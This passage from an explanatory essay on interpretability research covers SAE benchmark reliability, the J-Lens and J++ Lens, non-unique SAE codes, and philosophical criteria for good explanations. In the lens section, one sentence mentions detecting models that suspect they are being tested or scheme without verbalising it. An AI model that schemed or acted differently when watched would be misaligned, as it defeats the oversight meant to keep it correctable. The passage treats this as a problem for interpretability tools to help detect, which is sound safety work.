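Ayonrinde is the tenth of fifteen authors. According to the statement of contributions, Ayonrinde, Karvonen and Rager explored an evaluation based on description length, but none of the eight published evaluations uses that measure.

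### How far to trust the benchmark

David Chanin, another SAEBench co-author, later audited six of its evaluations in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). Chanin scored one SAE five times with different random seeds. For TPP with 50 deleted features, the average score was 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 to be distinguishable from a single run of each. Chanin also scored SAEs at many points during training. With 500 deleted features, SCR and TPP scores fell as training continued, so an untrained SAE would have scored higher than a trained one.

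Chanin concludes that nobody should use SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs. These are two of the five evaluations that Matryoshka SAEs won. Matryoshka SAEs also had a large advantage on absorption, which the audit didn't cover, so that result stands.

The other evaluations were steadier but had trouble detecting small differences between SAEs. Chanin trained each of four Matryoshka variants three times, and only seven of 34 metrics could distinguish the variants with confidence. Four of the seven measured reconstruction. These metrics separate SAEs most cleanly, but SAEBench found them to be poor guides to practical use. The best alternative in the audit was a newer form of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

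### Where SAEs stand in late 2026

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler baselines beat SAEs on several of their tasks. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority. Its SAEs had done worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on activations, at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts.

However, a probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect, while an SAE can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. Researchers still use SAEs for that reason, and Chanin still called them "a core interpretability tool" in May 2026. Researchers seem likely to keep using them, but it is less clear whether anyone can tell which new design is an improvement.

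### Reading words with the J++ Lens

Ayonrinde's latest project uses a lens, a tool that reads words from an activation without learning a dictionary or labeling features. A model's last step turns the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The older logit lens applies this step to an earlier layer, which works poorly if that layer stores information in a different form than the final layer does.

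The Jacobian lens, or J-Lens, corrects for the difference. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in the final activation changes when each number at the earlier layer changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many texts and positions, multiplies an activation by the average, and then applies the model's last step to produce a ranked list of tokens. Given "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", a good lens should show "Mars", which is in neither the question nor the answer.

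Ayonrinde and Lindsey made three changes for the J++ Lens:

- Some positions give very noisy Jacobians that spoil the average. The J++ Lens groups similar activations, fits a Jacobian to each group and combines them with learned weights, which mostly serve to discard the groups that give poor readings.
- It calculates the Jacobians with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation, which treats some parts of the network as constant so that errors build up less from layer to layer. This comes from the R-Lens, an earlier improvement. In one example from *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, the R-Lens found "Japan" in a question about sushi at layer 2, and the J-Lens only at layer 14.
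- It removes tokens with no clear meaning, such as strings of asterisks, from the list.

On tests with a known intermediate word, that word was among the top ten tokens 55.2% of the time, compared with 35.7% for the J-Lens and 37.7% for the R-Lens. The models ranged from 9 to 284 billion parameters. Some of the gain could come just from the last change, removing meaningless tokens, because each removal frees a place in the top ten. Ayonrinde led the project through Anthropic's Fellows Program, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the results as preliminary.

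Lenses may need large models to work well. The R-Lens had no advantage over the J-Lens on the smallest models tested. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the J-Lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers examined. The replication fitted the lens on at most 150 text sequences, compared with about 1,000 in the original, but increasing the number from 30 to 150 made almost no difference.

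A lens can also show only what fits in a single token, while an SAE feature can represent something with no one-word name. Ayonrinde and Lindsey hope better lenses will help people notice when a model suspects it is being tested or is scheming without writing it down. At 55% recall, a word's absence from the list would be weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept.

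## What makes an explanation of a neural network good

A method for explaining activations should at least give the same explanation for the same activation every time. In an October 2024 forum post, Ayonrinde argued that ordinary SAEs do not do this.

### Two codes for one activation

Call a list of feature activations a code. The argument needs only three features, the third of which is the second minus a multiple of the first: f₃ = f₂ − a·f₁. The codes (1, 1, 0) and (a + 1, 0, 1) then give the same reconstruction, because

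(a + 1)·f₁ + f₃ = (a + 1)·f₁ + f₂ − a·f₁ = f₁ + f₂

Both codes have two active features, so neither L0 nor error favors one over the other.

In the toy dictionary from the first section, f₁ could be French text, (1, 0, 0), and f₂ could be dates, (0, 0, 1). With a = 0.75 and f₃ rescaled to length one, f₃ is (−0.6, 0, 0.8). The reconstruction (3, 0, 2) can come from French text at 3 and dates at 2, or from French text at 4.5 and f₃ at 2.5. Suppose f₃ is most active on dates in English documents, so the labelling model labels it "dates in English text". The explanation from the first code is then "French text, and a date", and the explanation from the second is "French text, and a date in English text". The two explanations would agree if the label for f₃ were perfect, because it would include the fact that f₃ also subtracts some French. Real labels are rarely that exact, and the two codes differ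 more as a increases.

Training can break the tie in two ways. The L1 penalty is lower for the first code (5) than for the second (7), and any given encoder produces only one of them. Ayonrinde found both tie-breakers arbitrary. The L1 penalty adds a third criterion without a clear reason to prefer it to other penalties, and someone could train a different encoder for the same decoder and get the other code.

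Ayonrinde breaks the tie by choosing the code with the shorter description. Common values take fewer bits than rare ones. If an active French feature has the value 3 one time in 8 and 4.5 one time in 64, those values take 3 and 6 bits, so the first code is shorter as long as the other feature takes about the same number of bits in both. This works only if the number of bits depends on how common each value is. The simpler formula that Ayonrinde and colleagues used for GPT-2 gives every active feature the same number of bits, so the two codes tie again.

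Even with exact frequencies, two codes can be equally probable. The post claimed only that description length generally gives a unique answer. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) went further and listed uniqueness among three problems that description length had solved, but neither text proves uniqueness.

Ordinary SAEs don't always have the problem, either. A proposition in *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing* gives a condition under which a code with s active features is the only one that sparse. Every set of 2s directions must be linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. With two active features, every set of four must be independent, but f₁, f₂ and f₃ are already dependent. Random directions would almost certainly meet the condition for GPT-2, where an L0 of 65 requires every set of 130 directions to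 be independent in a space of 768 dimensions. But trained dictionaries aren't random. Feature splitting produces closely related directions, and any tolerance for error allows codes that match only approximately. How often real SAEs allow two very different codes is an empirical question.

### The Gemma Scope example

Ayonrinde looked for a real case in Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models. After a few minutes of searching on a laptop, Ayonrinde found three features that approximately fit the equation in an SAE with about 16,000 features. The automated labels for the first two were about symbols, and the label for the third was about expressing inability. The same activation could therefore be explained as being only about symbols or as also being about inability.

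However, a was only 0.01. If the equation holds closely, f₂ and f₃ point less than 0.6 degrees apart, and the codes are (1, 1, 0) and (1.01, 0, 1). The clash then arises because two nearly identical directions have unrelated labels, which may mean that one label is wrong. If the equation holds only loosely, the codes don't rebuild the same activation and the example fails.

Both labels could still be right. The labelling model labels a feature using the passages that activate it. Those passages depend on the encoder, so two features with almost the same decoder direction can be active on different text. Description length would help little in choosing between two such features, because the values 1 and 1.01 take about the same number of bits. The choice would depend on which feature is more common.

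Ayonrinde expected clashes to be worse in larger SAEs and in codes with more active features, but thought SAE users probably didn't need to make dramatic changes. They could go on treating the encoder's output as correct.

Later work suggests that advice was optimistic. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) studied cases where a unique sparse code exists and an unrestricted search could find it. They proved that a standard SAE encoder can't find the right code every time. In the toy example, a cutoff high enough to remove the spurious recipes' scores would also miss weak but genuine recipes. Different weights would change which mistakes the encoder makes but wouldn't eliminate them.

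O'Neill and colleagues also trained more complex encoders on GPT-2 activations and got more interpretable features. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) states that, in general, the gap disappears only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return the best code for every activation. An SAE can therefore go wrong either because its dictionary allows several equally good codes or because its encoder misses the single best one.

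### Whether there is anything to be right about

Calling one explanation correct assumes that the network contains something for it to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this assumption, which they call the Explanatory View, in their first 2025 paper. The argument has three steps:

1. Networks that generalise, meaning that they do well on data outside their training set, contain structure. The world has regularities, the training data inherit them, and a network can generalise only by learning some of them. By "structure" they mean compressibility: a short equation and a starting position can replace a long record of a pendulum's swings.
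2. This structure is an implicit explanation of what the network does. Its computations and intermediate activations show how it gets from input to output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal account of this process the ur-explanation.
3. A researcher's explanation can therefore be more or less faithful to the network, depending on how closely it matches the ur-explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi support the first two steps with the no-miracles argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made famous. According to this argument, the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they were far from the truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply it first to networks, whose success on new data suggests that their representations correspond to real things. They then apply it to researchers' explanations. If an explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and experiments that change those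 activations have the expected effects, the explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation.

One reply is that training selects for success, so success needs no miracle to explain it. This accounts for good performance on the training data better than it accounts for good performance on new data. A more serious problem is that the argument doesn't establish a single ur-explanation. A network's success may show that it tracks something real, but several descriptions at different levels of detail could capture this equally well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the ur-explanation is unique without a separate step to support this. They also concede that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb. In those cases, people may learn little from the ur-explanation about how the network generalises.

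### Matching the steps as well as the answer

The Explanatory View lets us distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match too. Formally, the explanation produces activations sᵢ at each layer i, and its explanatory faithfulness over a set of inputs is how closely these match the network's own activations xᵢ.

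For example, one program adds the numbers from 1 to 100 in order, with running totals of 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on. Another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both return 5,050. Someone who used the second program's formula to explain the first would predict the answer correctly but be wrong about how the program works. The mistake matters when the program breaks or when someone wants to change one of its steps.

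Faithfulness is well defined only once someone has chosen a measure of distance and a level of precision for "closely match." Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that both choices depend on the researcher's goals, since a safety guarantee needs more precision than crude steering does.

An exact copy of the network would match every activation at every layer, so it would get a perfect score for faithfulness while explaining nothing. The companion paper discusses a similar case, the "straightforward explanation", which is a complete record of the network's computation on one input. For GPT-2 small, that record would include roughly 100 million multiplications per token. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that this is a poor explanation because it compresses nothing. Simplicity therefore has to be a separate requirement alongside faithfulness.

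### What counts as mechanistic

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define mechanistic interpretability by four conditions that its explanations must meet. The last three examples in the table are theirs.

| Condition | What it requires | An explanation that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | It is about the network, not the software around it | The chatbot got the date right because it used a search tool |
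| Ontic | The things it refers to are real | The pen fell because the aether pushed a bottle into it |
| Causal-mechanistic | It goes from cause to effect without gaps | Ice cream sales were high because there were shark attacks |
| Falsifiable | It makes predictions that could turn out wrong | The seasons change when Zeus feels like it |

A record of every multiplication a network performs meets all four conditions, so meeting them shows that an explanation is of the right kind but not that it is good. An SAE by itself covers just one layer, so it can be at most part of a causal-mechanistic explanation.

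The definition excludes much of the older research on explainable AI, and critics can fairly object to the way it does so. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe earlier methods of explaining a trained model as producing accounts that correlate with its behaviour and may be "just-so stories". But mechanistic researchers also develop their explanations after training, and the companion paper cites several that turned out to be misleading. So the definition separates the two fields by their aims, and doesn't show that one succeeds more often.

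Earlier researchers also asked who an explanation is for, which none of the four conditions covers. *Explanation for Whom?* (2026) opens with an example in which a developer and a regulator study the same plot of which inputs mattered and disagree about whether it explains anything. Faithfulness and sparsity describe how the plot relates to the model, but not whether it answers the developer's or the regulator's question.

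Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply in an appendix that they attach no value judgment to the word "mechanistic" and that other kinds of interpretability could well be useful. In the main text, they accept that the best explanation depends on what people already know and want to do, and they call for more work with social scientists. This answers the charge of dismissiveness fairly well. It also means that knowing an explanation meets the four conditions gives little indication of whether it will help anyone.

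### Whether people can understand networks at all

Looking for good explanations would be futile if large networks were too complex for people to understand. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* traces the claim that they are too complex to the belief that quality and interpretability inherently conflict, either in neural networks or in learning generally. A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, the size of 200,000 one-megabyte books. Compressed a thousandfold, an explanation would still fill 200 books. If the model performs well because it has learned a vast number of small regularities, any short explanation has to leave most of them out.

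Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise that interpretability depends on people being able to understand neural networks. They call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class". In its weak form, they can understand most of the important behaviour. The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which people couldn't understand even with good explanations and plenty of time.

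They offer no arguments that the principle is true and leave the definition of the complexity class to future work, so no one can test the principle yet. They do draw an analogy with computers, any of which can simulate any other given enough time and memory. But a simulation, like an exact copy, can reproduce what a network does without explaining it. A person with enough time and paper could carry out every multiplication in GPT-2 without learning why it predicts a particular word.

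An appendix to the first paper suggests that the length of a good explanation should grow more slowly than the number of parameters. This condition is too weak to guarantee that anyone could read the explanation. If the length in bits were the number of parameters to the power of 0.9, an explanation of the model with 100 billion parameters would still take about 8 billion bits, or 1,000 of the same books.

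In their better replies, Ayonrinde and Jaburi aim for less than a complete explanation. A researcher can explain a network's behaviour on a limited set of inputs, at the precision a task requires, and the weak principle allows some behaviour to remain unexplained. This seems enough for many uses, such as finding out why a model refuses a certain kind of request. It helps less with guaranteeing that a model is safe, because the unexplained behaviour could be dangerous. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that if there were a convincing case against even the weak principle, researchers in the field should consider working on something else.

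### Four accounts of a good explanation

The companion paper is about how to choose between explanations that are already of the right kind. It opens with a dispute between two teams that studied how networks learn the same algebraic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect criteria, which they call explanatory virtues, from four traditions in the philosophy of science.

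The Bayesian account favors explanations that make the observed data probable and rule out a lot of other data. It also rewards explaining observations together, which the paper calls co-explanation:

co-explanation = log [P(all the data) / product of P(each observation)]

All the probabilities assume that the explanation is true. Suppose two observations each have a probability of 1/4, and the pair has a probability of 1/8 instead of the 1/16 it would have if they were independent. The explanation then scores log₂ 2, or one bit, for connecting them.

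The Kuhnian account, named after the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, adds consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness. An explanation is fruitful if it succeeds on data that nobody had when it was proposed. The paper distinguishes three kinds of simplicity: the number of things an explanation refers to, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could produce it. L0 measures the first kind and description length measures the second, so the 2024 proposal in effect replaced one kind of simplicity with another.

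The Deutschian account follows the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that a good explanation is hard to vary. In the Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter misses her daughter, but another goddess would do just as well. In the scientific explanation, the tilt of the Earth's axis can't be replaced so easily. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if small edits can't raise log(accuracy) − complexity. If complexity is measured in bits, maximizing this score is the same as minimizing description length, which is the bits for the explanation plus the bits for the data it fails to predict. The definition should also require that small edits lower the score. Otherwise the myth would qualify, since swapping one goddess for another changes neither accuracy nor complexity.

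Finally, the nomological account favors explanations that appeal to general laws. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" is a law, whereas "All members of the 1964 school board are bald" may be true, but only by coincidence.

SAEs have a mixed record on these criteria. They make testable predictions and use one dictionary for every activation at a layer. But some active features have little effect on the model's output, so a researcher could change them without making the explanation worse at predicting what the model does. Circuits, which trace how parts of a network work together on a task, give better causal explanations. They do poorly on unification, because researchers usually study each circuit separately and few general laws predict which circuits a network will contain.

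### Why compact proofs come out ahead

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are most hopeful about compact proofs, a way to test an explanation by turning it into a mathematical guarantee about the network's accuracy. Suppose a small network picks the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. Running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs would prove exactly how accurate it is, but this would be slow. If an explanation shows that the network compares numbers in pairs, a proof might need to check only the 4,096 pairs. The proof would guarantee a minimum accuracy, perhaps 90% when the true figure is 99%. A good explanation brings the guarantee close to the true accuracy while keeping the proof quick to check.

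Compact proofs penalize an exact copy of the network, which gives a perfect guarantee but requires the longest proof. They also penalize explanations that are simple but wrong, because these give weak guarantees or none. Compact proofs therefore measure accuracy and simplicity together, much as description length was meant to for SAEs.

The ratings of each method call for some caution because they are Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own judgments, and Jaburi has co-written research on compact proofs. These proofs are measured by how much computation it takes to check them, which may not reflect how hard they are for a person to understand. The paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues, but they assign no fixed weights and leave the trade-off to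 the researcher when these virtues conflict.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that the field mainly lacks good evaluation criteria, not new methods, and propose actionability as a more practical standard. The virtues framework can accommodate this, since it counts usefulness on later tasks as a kind of fruitfulness, but the two approaches differ on how much priority it should have. A crude explanation that helps engineers fix a model would do well by the actionability standard even if it were neither unifying nor hard to vary.

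### Teaching people the model's concepts

An explanation can be faithful and short and still fail because the reader lacks the concepts it uses. In the 2025 position paper on two-way communication, Ayonrinde argues that a good explanation must be faithful to the model, understandable to the person and effectively communicated. He argues that current methods concentrate on faithfulness. If a model uses a concept that people don't have, the usual approach is to find the nearest familiar label. Ayonrinde suggests teaching people the new concept instead, an approach the paper calls Concept Enrichment.

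The paper proposes two ways to do this, both using the model's own representations as teaching material. Pre-Explanation Learning teaches the concept before the explanation, and Mechanistic Socratic Explanation teaches it through questions and answers. If either worked well, some concepts that now look alien would turn out to be only unfamiliar.

Chess provides some evidence that this is possible. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero and showed example positions to four top grandmasters, who all then got better at solving positions of the same kind. But grandmasters are unusually capable students, and chess gives clear feedback on whether someone has learned the right thing. It would be harder to check whether a person had understood an unnamed feature of a language model, because there would be no correct move to test them on.

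John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim made a related proposal in *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), which recommends inventing new words for concepts that people and models don't yet share. In one demonstration, they taught a model a new word that controlled the length of its answers. That example transfers a human concept to the model, while Concept Enrichment mainly transfers concepts from models to people, but the two approaches could work together. A new word would give people and models a common way to refer to a concept, and Concept Enrichment's lessons would give people a reason to think that both use the word for the same concept.
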